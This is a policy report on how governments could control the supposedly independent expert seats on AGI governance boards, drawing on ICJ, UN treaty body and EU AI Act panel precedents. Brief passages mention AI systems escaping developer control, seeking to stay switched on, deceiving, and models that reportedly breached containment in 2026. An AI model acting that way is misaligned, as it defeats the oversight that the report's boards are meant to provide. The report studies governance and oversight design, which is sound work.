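# Selecting independent experts for AGI governance boards

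## What AGI governance boards are and why they would have independent experts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier laboratories, are private, but a number of researchers and think tanks have drawn up plans for governments to take over this work, alone or together. An AGI governance board would have the power to approve, limit or stop the main decisions of such a project, including whether to train a larger model or put a finished one to use. No such board exists yet. In several of the plans, technical experts would sit on the board alongside government representatives or instead of them. The governments running the project would most likely choose the experts who are supposed to check it.

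The simplest version is a project that one state runs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. She cites an official commission on US-China relations that in 2024 urged a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the multinational version, which several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) ranks a private, a national and a US-led allied project on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility. He reasons partly that a project with several decision-makers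 would be harder to misuse than a project with one, and those decision-makers would meet on a board.

People define AGI differently, which could affect when a board's powers begin. MacAskill sets the bar at systems that do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them, experts included. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, ties AGI development to computing power, with one threshold at training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 200 times as many. If a board's powers began at AGI, they would have taken effect years ago under Christoph's threshold but not yet under MacAskill's. Deciding what counts as AGI is partly a technical judgment.

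### Expert seats and state delegates

A state delegate represents a government and acts on its instructions, while a member in an expert seat is chosen for their knowledge, serves in a personal capacity, and takes instructions from no one.

A government delegate can be as competent as an independent expert. A government can send its best computer scientist as a delegate, and that person will still vote as the ministry asks. The ministry may legitimately replace a delegate who stops following its line, but an expert's seat is independent only if the ministry cannot do the same to the expert. Existing bodies blur this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its members may be as independent-minded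 as anyone in the field, but governments nominated most of them.

The case for expert seats is partly that the board would have to judge technical evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's technical teams to bring the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The board would vote on it before and after the main training run, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and whenever the model is to get wider access to data or computing power. Going ahead would require a supermajority. A delegate with no technical training would have to take the project staff's word for most of the safety case. Governments also have a motive to believe that a system is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a project that fears being overtaken by a rival may accept some risk of catastrophe when test results are inconclusive. An expert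 who does not answer to a government in the project has less reason to accept that risk.

Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Manhattan Project as a warning. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear energy. They were not full members, and the committee could ignore their recommendations. The four reached a consensus on using the bomb against Japan, and many of their colleagues protested in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. She concludes that experts need full membership and binding votes. But selection matters too, because the four agreed on a question that divided their profession. A different four might well have given different advice, and a binding vote would have made the choice of advisers matter more.

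The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Building CERN for AI* (2025), its blueprint for a European AI institution. CFG proposes a board of political representatives from the member countries, with no scientists or industry leaders. It argues that the public can hold such representatives accountable for strategy, and that AI has become so political that a neutral-looking board would only be "opening the way for backdoor influence".

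The second reason is the better one. If governments are going to pick the experts anyway, it is more honest to call them government delegates than independent experts. Expert seats are therefore worth having only if the procedure for filling them keeps governments from choosing, and whether any procedure does so is an empirical question.

CFG proposes two expert boards that would report to the member countries' political representatives and give them impartial advice. The Mission Alignment Board would carry out internal audits on strategic matters. The representatives would choose its first members, who would later propose their own successors, subject to the representatives' approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on the spread of models, and the representatives could appoint its members directly. Governments would have the final say on who sits on both boards, and CFG writes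 in its summary that "ultimate control would remain with member countries".

### What the proposals specify

Hastings-Woodhouse goes furthest, proposing a civilian-led board of technical experts whose authority comes from an act of Congress. The board would approve or refuse the training of any large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a model inside the project for certain kinds of research. It would not decide how the United States uses the technology strategically, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful. For appointments, she points to US nuclear safety bodies, whose members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. For one of these, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

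She acknowledges that copying this is difficult because nuclear safety has a fairly settled idea of who counts as an expert, and AI risk does not. Machine-learning researchers in general give more conservative estimates of the risk than people who work on safety. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, and their familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they saw the danger. The statute's definition of expertise will therefore tilt the board toward one view of the risk before anyone names a candidate.

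She would look for people who understand catastrophic risks specifically, both at independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research and at two federal agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. By independence, she means here independence from the laboratories. In a project run by the federal government, members from those two agencies would be overseeing their own employer.

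MacAskill bases his model on Intelsat, the organisation the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States initially held 60.1% of the votes, and the most important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. "Intelsat for AGI" would work similarly. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would send a representative to the board of governors. Votes would be based on equity, with 52% for the United States and a combined 15% for the other founding members. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

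None of these seats is for an expert. The plan gives experts a role only in its definition of AGI, under which an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when the project has achieved it. The treaty's terms are provisional, and the members would have to replace them with definitive ones within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner. The committee's decision could therefore start the five-year period for replacing the terms that give the United States its majority. MacAskill, who calls the plan work in progress, does not specify who picks the committee. The choice is not on his list of major decisions, so under the current draft it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

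Christoph proposes a United Nations agency with a Scientific Advisory Board that, despite its name, would approve AGI research proposals. The board's members would include researchers from laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They would serve five-year terms and wait two years before serving again. The agency's General Assembly would elect the Executive Council "and other governance bodies", which presumably include the advisory board. In the Assembly, a country with advanced AI would start with 100 votes and a country in the lowest tier with 25. Christoph does not explain who could nominate candidates or whether the Assembly would have to choose from a list.

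Other proposals give very little detail about boards. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They give criteria for admitting its researchers (expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, international representation) but no design for a board. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a plan for countries that cannot reach the frontier alone, recommends combining oversight by member states with operational autonomy for appointed leaders, but does not specify the composition of any board. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is meant to stop a technology rather than build one, includes a technical body with a Director-General. The United States and China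 would jointly appoint the Director-General and could recall him or her, and each could veto the body's decisions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, also proposed a mixed membership in July 2026, for a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others.

The gap is understandable, because most of these writers are still arguing about whether such a project should exist. Belfield says nobody has systematically evaluated the details of one. But if a project goes ahead, government negotiators will write the missing rules and decide how much control to leave themselves.

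### Five points of control

After the decision to create an expert seat, a government has five chances to get the person it wants appointed.

1. **Eligibility.** A rule defines who may be a candidate. If it demands a security clearance, say, then whichever government grants clearances can keep anyone out.
2. **Nomination.** A nominating body puts names forward. However well qualified people are, they have no chance if nobody with the right to nominate wants them.
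3. **Shortlisting.** Someone cuts the nominees down to a handful, often in private and without giving reasons.
4. **Appointment.** The appointing authority performs the formal act. This is a formality if the authority must accept the names it receives, and it decides everything if the authority may refuse them or look elsewhere.
5. **Removal and replacement.** A government that had no say in choosing a member may still be able to dismiss that member, decline to renew the term, or leave the seat empty afterwards.

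A selection method is best judged by who decides at each of these points, because its name can be misleading. For example, an "election" in which a ministry draws up the ballot is in effect a ministerial appointment.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board shows how the test works. Congress would write the eligibility rule, an academy might supply names, and the president would choose. Since the academy's list only assists, the president could presumably choose someone who isn't on it. The president also heads the executive branch, which runs the project. The Senate's consent is a serious check only when the other party controls the chamber. Her recommendations for the board include no rule on removal, so a president who lost a dispute over appointments might still be able to dismiss members.

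So far, we have seen how governments behave at these points only under mild conditions, because the existing expert panels on AI only advise. The panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave only technical feedback, and neither the United Nations' scientific panel on AI nor the expert panel under the European Union's AI Act can halt a project. A government can ignore advice it dislikes, but a binding vote against a training run would stop the run. A board with that power would probably face more pressure than any of these panels has, so a procedure that fails to protect an advisory panel is unlikely to protect the board.

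### The example board

This report compares methods using an example board with seven expert seats. The qualified pool, meaning everyone certified as meeting the published requirements, has 60 people. Of these, 12 would follow the wishes of the host government, meaning the government of the country where the project is based. These 12 are called "government-aligned" candidates, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

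The 12 make up 20% of the pool, so a seven-member board that mirrored the pool would have 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 of them. The government needs four votes to win under a simple majority rule and five under a two-thirds rule. If it could choose the members freely, it could fill all seven seats from its 12.

It can also gain a majority without interfering in the appointment stage. Suppose it gets the eligibility rule narrowed so that the pool falls to 20 people, including all 12 of its own. They now make up 60% of the pool, so a fair choice would give them an average of 4.2 of the seven seats, which is a majority. Or suppose selection was reasonably fair and only three of the seven members are aligned with it. If the terms of two of the other four end and the government names no successors, its three members can outvote the remaining two.

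The number 12 is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not an estimate. Real experts do not divide into those who obey the government and those who are independent of it. Someone may side with the government on exports and against it on safety, agree with it sincerely, or join the board as a loyalist and stop being one after a year of reading safety cases. The example also assumes the hard case, in which only the government knows who the 12 are. If outsiders could identify them, the eligibility rule could exclude them.

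## How governments come to choose experts who are called independent

Governments nominate and elect the people who fill many of the United Nations' expert seats, and those people then serve "in their personal capacity". The UN's human rights treaty bodies, the committees that check whether states comply with the main human rights treaties, work this way. ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, explains that members owe their committee absolute impartiality even though states elect them.

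Members who serve in a "personal capacity" must use their own judgment, but the government can still choose people whose judgment already agrees with its own. On the example board, outsiders would have no grounds to object to any of the government's 12, since all of them meet the published requirements.

### National groups at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, has a nomination stage designed to limit governments' influence over the choice of judges. *National Groups (Permanent Court of Arbitration)* (Jorritsma, 2017) traces its history. In 1907 states tried to set up a permanent court but gave up because they could not agree on how to choose the judges. In 1920 a committee of jurists tried again for the League of Nations. Its members agreed unanimously that governments should not have full discretion over the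 choice, and the Dutch member, Bernard Loder, spoke of the "moral weakness of all political bodies".

The committee gave the right to nominate judges to groups from an older institution, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which is mainly a list of people available to settle disputes. Each member state puts up to four people on the list, and they form its national group. The committee reasoned that governments would still have some influence, because they had appointed the nominators, but would not pick the nominees. The ICJ adopted the rule almost word for word in 1945.

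1. At least three months beforehand, the UN Secretary-General invites the national groups to nominate. Five of the court's 15 seats come up every three years, each for a nine-year term.
2. Each group may name up to four people, no more than two of them from its own country. The court's statute recommends that the group first consult its country's highest court, law faculties and academies.
3. The Secretary-General circulates an alphabetical list of nominees with their CVs. Nobody formally checks whether they are qualified.
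4. The General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which in the 15-member Security Council means eight votes. The permanent members have no veto.

In practice, governments are involved well before the vote, which is their only formal role. The foreign ministry usually appoints the national group, and often chooses its own people, such as serving or former ministers, legal advisers and diplomats. Belgium traditionally keeps officials out of its group, but no rule requires other countries to do the same. Members have six-year terms, but some governments have replaced them early. The Permanent Court's office accepts this because the treaties don't forbid it. Luxembourg's national group protested in 1993 that a government could use such a replacement to promote or block a particular nomination.

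Many states have no standing group. Jorritsma counts 73 out of 117 member states with one in 2015, or 62%, down from about 85% in the years up to 2013. Some of the fall may reflect a new penalty for states behind on their payments. A state without a standing group puts together a temporary one for the election at hand, so its government picks the nominators when it may already know whom it wants them to nominate.

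National groups nominate candidates for the International Court of Justice, but their correspondence with the UN passes through their governments. Oyarzabal (2024), in *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice*, points out that the Secretary-General's letter goes to foreign ministries, and that nominations come back through each state's mission in New York. A ministry that dislikes its group's choice can therefore fail to forward it. Oyarzabal would regard that as undue interference, but the possibility gives the group a reason to consider the government's preferences beforehand. The statute doesn't require this routine. He recommends that the UN write to the groups directly, which would be easy because the Permanent Court of Arbitration keeps an up-to-date list of their members.

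It is harder to establish how often governments direct the groups. The most substantial attempt is *Selecting International Judges* (2010), by Ruth Mackenzie, Kate Malleson, Penny Martin and Philippe Sands. According to Ambos's review, *International Courts and Their Judges* (2012), the four researchers sent a questionnaire on national nomination processes to judges, lawyers and officials, interviewed staff at the missions in New York, and carried out case studies of nine countries in different regions. They concluded that most of the states they studied did not follow the spirit of the ICJ's statute when nominating candidates, and sometimes violated its explicit terms. Some candidates had come through an open process based on merit, while others were nominated because they were the minister's best friend or the minister.

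Ambos considers the data solid but not fully representative. Nine countries are enough to show that the problem isn't confined to one region or one bad government, but they can't establish how common it is across the UN. Jorritsma is more cautious, and cites documented cases of groups that acted independently as well as cases of government influence, but complains that states reveal too little for anyone to settle the matter.

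The book also covers the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Its written requirements for judges are stricter and include experience in criminal law or a relevant branch of international law. A state may nominate candidates through its national group or through the procedure it uses for its own top judges. Mackenzie and her co-authors judged that selection for the two courts was broadly the same, and doubted that the ICC's rules had produced better judges. Stricter eligibility rules did not help much when governments could still choose freely among the people who met them.

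As early as the 1940s, a committee of experts from Allied countries concluded that the national groups had failed to reduce the role of politics and that governments might as well nominate candidates openly. The founders of the UN kept the groups anyway. The 1920 committee had designed the groups to stand between governments and nominees, but it let governments appoint the groups and, as it turned out, dismiss them. An AGI plan that has an independent committee make nominations would have the same weakness if the host government picked the committee.

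### Votes for people and votes for countries

At the voting stage, states trade votes, promising to support one country's candidate in return for support in another election. Oyarzabal thinks this is arguably unavoidable. Members of the Security Council are especially well placed to do this because they vote in both organs and can trade each vote separately, even supporting different candidates for the same seat. States don't usually publish these bargains, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

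Some of that evidence comes from election results. When an ICJ judge dies or resigns, the seat is formally open to candidates of any nationality. Oyarzabal's figures include ten such elections in which a compatriot of the former judge ran against candidates from other countries, and the compatriot won eight. Sitting judges have also lost when their country became unpopular over policies they were not responsible for. He links the defeat of the British judge in 2017 partly to Brexit and a dispute over the Chagos Islands, and the defeat of the Russian judge in 2023 to the invasion of Ukraine.

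In *When states elect the experts*, Maastricht University's summary of her research, the political scientist Valentina Carraro writes that negotiations among states often influence elections to the human rights treaty bodies, and that vague rules let each government nominate as it likes. The United Kingdom advertises the posts in major newspapers. Other countries choose their nominees in private and sometimes nominate people with close ties to the government.

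The British approach is unusual. Amnesty International (2018) reported that most states at a meeting on these elections had no formal, open nomination process, though some informally consulted academics, civil society and former committee members. According to the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), states at the meeting said that openly selected candidates were easier to promote and more likely to win. If so, open selection is in a government's own interest, at least when it cares more about winning the seat than about who fills it.

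The United Nations (2012) counted 31 diplomats or government officials among the 171 members of its treaty bodies, or 18.1%. Academics were the largest group, with 49 members, and another 25 were judges or lawyers. The figure is old, and it probably understates the link to governments, because the UN classified people by their current position and would not necessarily have counted a retired ambassador as a diplomat.

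Drawing on a survey and 40 interviews, Carraro (2019) concluded in *Electing the Experts* that these committees' overall level of independent expertise was surprisingly high, given how politics shapes their elections. Much of her evidence is the opinions of people involved with the committees, but her explanation is plausible. The committees decide by consensus, which filters out the views of members who lean toward a government. In 2018 Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee, spoke against abortion as the committee adopted a text on the right to life. His statements contradicted parts of the text, and Carraro suggests that the need for consensus had kept his views out of it.

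This is the most encouraging evidence in the record on state nomination, but only part of it would carry over to an AGI governance board. A committee can leave one member's opinion out of a report, whereas a vote on a training run ends in a yes or a no. Requiring consensus protects the public only when the project cannot proceed until the board agrees. If all seven experts on the example board had to approve a run, a single independent member could stop it, even if the other six were aligned with the government. But if the run were already under way and the board had to agree unanimously to halt it, one aligned member could keep it going.

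### The International AI Safety Report

In AI, governments nominate the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, but their nominees take no part in writing it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one member. More than 100 experts, led by the chair, Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content.

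Each government could nominate one person, and their choices differed. In July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* showed a professor of computer science for Brazil, the serving Chief Science Advisor for Canada, and no one yet for Australia. Panel members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, which is a reasonable argument for letting governments choose them.

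A single government, the UK, made the most important appointment by choosing Bengio as chair. He has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and sits on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Few people would think he represents British interests, but the procedure did not guarantee an independent chair. A government that wanted a milder report could have chosen a chair likely to produce one, and the experts' discretion over the content would then have mattered less.

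An AGI project could copy the arrangement by putting state nominees on a panel that comments and letting only the experts vote. Governments accepted this division for a report that endorses no particular policy, but they probably would not accept it for a board that can refuse a training run.

### The case for state nomination

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argue that governments may listen more to bodies they helped to choose. They were responding to a draft UN resolution that would have had the General Assembly elect a 40-member advisory committee, whose members would serve in a personal capacity, alongside a committee of experts. An earlier UN document, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), had suggested open nominations under a selection committee.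 Morse, Trager and Lall would give the advisory committee's 40 seats to states rather than to individuals serving in a personal capacity.

In one plan, a UN office screens open applications and proposes 15 to 20 experts, and a council of 40 states approves the slate. People who currently work for a government or a company, or who earn significant consulting fees from either, cannot apply. The council also approves the experts' annual report. Any state may add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text takes a two-thirds majority, or 27 states.

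Morse and colleagues argue that some indirect political influence makes countries more likely to find the work relevant, and that governments which have backed a report will publicise it and act on it. They cite two precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a 36-state council that appoints its expert Air Navigation Commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-state board that approves updates to safety standards. These precedents show that states and experts can work in this arrangement, but they don't test the argument, because Morse and colleagues do not compare them with bodies whose experts governments had no part in choosing.

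The argument is a good one for an advisory panel, since a report that governments ignore achieves little. It is weaker for a board whose decisions are binding, because that board needs the host government to obey it whether or not the government finds its work interesting. A government with no say over the members might be quicker to repeal the law or leave the treaty that created the board. That is a reason to give states some role in choosing members, but not to let each state name its own expert.

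The Oxford plan has the advantage that states would influence the choice openly, as members of a council. It still leaves room for pressure. The experts would serve renewable two-year terms, so a member who wanted to stay might need the council's approval again fairly soon. The plan bars only current government employees, so an official could resign from a ministry and apply the next day.

Fairness to poorer countries is another argument for state nomination. An open competition would probably favour people with long publication records and employers who can spare them, and those people are concentrated in rich countries. State nomination lets every government put candidates forward. The UN's 2012 figures offer some support for this argument. African members held 25% of the treaty body seats, while African states accounted for 28% of memberships in the underlying treaties, which is close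 to proportional. Asia did worse, with 17% of seats against 24% of memberships. The group of Western European and other states held 26% of seats with 16% of memberships.

A universal right to nominate has achieved less at the ICJ, where, by Oyarzabal's count, 144 of the 193 UN member states have never had a judge. The right also helps a country less if it lacks the staff or habits to use it. In 2015, only about a third of the African members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration had a standing national group, compared with nine in ten in the Western group. Regional balance doesn't require ministries to nominate, because the rules could reserve some of the board's seats for each region and let someone else propose the names.

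### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders rarely see a government choose an expert. *Strengthening from Within*, an Open Society Foundations study of how 22 countries nominate people to regional human rights courts and commissions, describes the process as largely unknown and often secret. Still, public documents tend to contain some evidence of government choice.

The easiest sign of government control to find is serving officials among the members. Anyone with the membership list can look them up online and repeat the UN's 2012 count of such officials. If a separate body nominates the experts, its members need the same scrutiny, because a ministry that controls the nominators has less need to put its own staff on the board. But a low count proves little about independence, because a government that expects people to check will nominate a friendly professor instead.

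The number of names each country puts forward also matters. If the rules guarantee a country a place, a government that submits only one name, as for the AI Safety Report's panel, has in effect made the choice. The European Court of Human Rights has one judge per country but requires each government to submit three candidates. A panel of experts gives confidential advice on the candidates before the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elects one. Oyarzabal believes that vetting there and at the ICC has reduced the role of politics over time, but the government still draws up the list and can look for three candidates it likes.

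If governments endorse candidates openly, outsiders can compare the endorsed candidates with those appointed. Suppose the host government of the example board endorses 20 of the 60 people in the pool, and all seven appointees come from those 20. If the endorsements had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance of this would be about 1 in 5,000. The government may have endorsed the best people, but the appointing authority would then have to show how it compared them with the other 40. This test requires the board to publish both the endorsements and the appointments, and a government can defeat it by making its wishes known in private.

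When an election has exactly as many candidates as seats, the voters have nothing to decide, and the real choice takes place earlier. ISHR's *#HRCelections2026* (2026) recorded that the General Assembly filled 15 seats on the UN Human Rights Council on 13 October 2026, and that the regional groups had put forward exactly 15 candidates. The real choice therefore took place inside those groups. That council consists of states, but elections to expert committees can also lose competition. In GQUAL's *Open Statement*, three organisations warned that the small number of nominees for the 2026 election to the UN's disability rights committee was affecting competition for the seats.

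Finally, an expert who needs the home government to renominate them for another term has a reason to avoid annoying it, and that reason gets stronger as the term runs out. Long service alone doesn't show obedience. France has reappointed one member of its national group continuously since 1980, perhaps only because that member is good at the job. But anyone can read the renewal rule before the first member takes a seat, and a government can't hide it by choosing a more respectable candidate.

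## Setting eligibility rules and opening the pool of candidates

Researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk, so whoever writes the eligibility rule has to take a side and can bias the board's membership before anyone nominates a candidate.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning, the obvious eligibility criterion, as proof that someone can assess the risks of frontier models. A researcher can spend a career making models more accurate without studying how one might escape its developers' control. She cites informal polling at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, which found that many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". She thinks experience of testing and verifying defence technology may be useful alongside knowledge of catastrophic risk.

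### The survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) bases part of its argument on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. About 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

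Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The safety researchers knew the harder machine-learning concepts less well than other respondents did.

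Field's results are weaker than Hastings-Woodhouse's summary suggests. The 63% includes people who had heard of instrumental convergence but knew little more about it. The correlation between knowing the concept and agreeing that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Professional groups differed more. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the "overstated" statement an average of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' nine averages in the survey are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, but the gap is still wide and in the expected direction. A host government that wanted its training runs approved could require a long publication record in machine learning, and would probably get a less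 worried board without knowing who the candidates were. The board would not necessarily be complacent, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

A requirement for risk expertise has the opposite bias. People who think the danger is negligible seldom spend years studying it, so the rule would mostly admit people who were worried to begin with. Field suggests that many people are sceptical because they don't know the research, but it is just as possible that worried people seek the research out. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against ignorance as the cause of scepticism, though five minutes of reading is a weak test.

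The objection about bias is correct, but it doesn't make publication records a better measure. A fairer rule would test candidates on the work the board has to do. Candidates could review a sample safety case with known flaws and try to find them, which a sceptic could do as well as a pessimist. The rule could also divide the seats by skill. The example board might have three risk researchers, two people who have built large models and two specialists in testing safety-critical systems. Whoever sets those numbers has a good deal of power, so the numbers belong in the founding law or treaty, where changing them takes a public decision.

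### The scientific panel under the EU AI Act

The European Union has recently tried a large open competition. Its main AI law, the AI Act, provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) describes the expertise needed only broadly (scientific, technical or "sociotechnical") and leaves the detailed criteria to each call for applications. The Commission writes the calls, so it can redefine expertise every two years, when the members' terms end.

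The non-profit Future of Life Institute, in *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), asked for the regulation to name the technical fields. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), wanted the Commission to consider ethics, law and the behavioural sciences as well. Both requests are reasonable, and naming the fields in the regulation would also have had the advantage of limiting the Commission's discretion.

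The Commission opened the competition on 16 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and closed it on 14 September. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), candidates needed a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact", and independence from AI providers. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

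- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases
- technical measures to reduce risk
- misuse and risks from deployment, including biological weapons and manipulation
- the use of models for cyberattacks
- security at the companies that make the models
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception and loss of control
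- measuring the computing power used in training

Candidates needed expertise in only one of the listed areas, so a specialist in measuring computing power could qualify without any settled view on catastrophe. This makes the list less likely to favor people worried about catastrophe than a general requirement for risk expertise would be. But "equivalent" experience and "proven" impact are open to interpretation, and the Commission decided how broadly to interpret them.

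The regulation allows up to 60 members, and the European Commission appointed 60. It announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed. Most members work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members include Yoshua Bengio. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

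According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed to questions the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 about models that had breached containment.

Applicants put themselves forward, so no national government controlled nomination. But the Commission, the executive body that the panel advises, wrote the criteria, assessed the applicants and made the appointments. In an AGI project run by one state, the equivalent would be an open call in which the president's staff chose the members.

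### Quotas for nationality

Under the regulation, each country in the European Economic Area (EEA, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must have at least one national on the panel and can have no more than three. With 30 countries and 60 places, this minimum determines the nationality of up to half the panel. EEA nationals must also fill at least 48 of the 60 places (four fifths), which leaves at most 12 for everyone else.

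The European Commission's list of members has 49 EEA nationals and 11 others, one fewer than the maximum allowed. The 11 include two people each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one from China. Every EEA country except Liechtenstein has a member. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three, six have two, and 16 have one. Germany, with more than 80 million people, has three times as many members as Malta, with about half a million.

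Quotas of this kind can reduce the panel's expertise. The ACM committee warned that a limit of three might exclude scarce specialists who work only in certain regions. The final text allows exceptions if the limits would leave important fields uncovered, or if a country has no qualified applicant. The Future of Life Institute supported the quotas because they prevent a few countries from dominating.

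A guaranteed seat also gives the national government a much smaller group of people to influence. Suppose a country has five qualified people, one of whom is the government's favourite. If all five apply and the Commission chooses without regard to allegiance, the favourite has a 1 in 5 chance of the guaranteed seat. If the government talks three of the others out of applying, the chance rises to 1 in 2. In an open pool of 60, talking three people out of applying would raise the favourite's chance of a given seat only from 1 in 60 to 1 in 57.

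Such persuasion need not look improper. Many of the qualified people in a small country work for public universities or agencies, so a ministry can encourage one of them to apply while a head of department discourages another by mentioning next year's workload. Whether any government did this for the EU panel is unknown, partly because the Commission does not have to publish how many people applied from each country.

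The EU rule weakens this kind of influence in one way: it counts nationality rather than residence, so people who work abroad can fill their country's seats. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists an Italian member at Oxford and a Spanish one at Cambridge. Their home governments presumably have a harder time pressuring them.

An AGI governance board should cap the host country's seats and guarantee it none. Suppose the host country has 15 nationals in the example board's pool, including all 12 government-aligned candidates. If a seat were reserved for those 15 and filled without regard to allegiance, an aligned candidate would get it 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a seat open to everyone. With a cap of one seat, the government could get at most one of its 12 onto the board, even if it made the appointments itself. The cap would fail if the government also had reliable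 allies among the foreign candidates.

Guaranteed seats for other countries are harder to refuse, because governments may want one in return for joining the project. But seven seats are too few for 30 countries, and reserving each seat for a single country would make the board resemble a group of state delegates. Seats for whole regions would at least draw on larger pools of candidates.

Even without any interference, people readily mistake a nationality quota for state representation. Stieffatre, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, reported that each member state had to nominate a candidate, but the regulation contains no such rule. ELLIS announced that its researchers were "representing" their countries, including one "representing China" who works in Toronto and Tübingen, although they all serve in a personal capacity.

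A range of nationalities also doesn't guarantee a range of outlooks. Ten of the 60 members belong to ELLIS. Five, each of a different nationality, are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge. One person is in both groups, so the two institutions account for 14 members, almost a quarter of the panel. They may well be the best people available, but a rule meant to bring in different perspectives should probably limit members per institution as well as per country.

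### Statements from public authorities

Applicants to the EU panel could attach a statement from a public authority in an EEA country confirming their expertise. This can help someone who has spent ten years in a national cybersecurity agency, and who may have few publications but extensive knowledge that only the agency can vouch for. But a government could also use the statement to tell the Commission which candidates it prefers.

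This gives governments less influence than a right to nominate. The statements were optional, and no rule obliged the Commission to give them any weight. They could still matter when two candidates for a small country's seat looked equally good. The regulation makes the Commission publish the members' CVs and declarations of interests but does not mention these statements, so outsiders can't check whether candidates with official backing did better. An AGI governance board should either refuse such statements or publish them all. For candidates whose work is secret, it could accept a confidential reference and publish the name of the agency that wrote it.

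### Open calls, invitations and rosters

An open call prevents a government from excluding qualified people by never mentioning them. The UN also used one for its scientific panel on AI. Its results depend on who hears about the call and who has time to apply. Governments can legitimately influence who hears about it. For example, Portugal's public research funder, FCT, advertised the EU competition and urged people to apply early. An open call also does little to restrain the appointing authority's final selection, since it may be free to choose among hundreds of qualified applicants.

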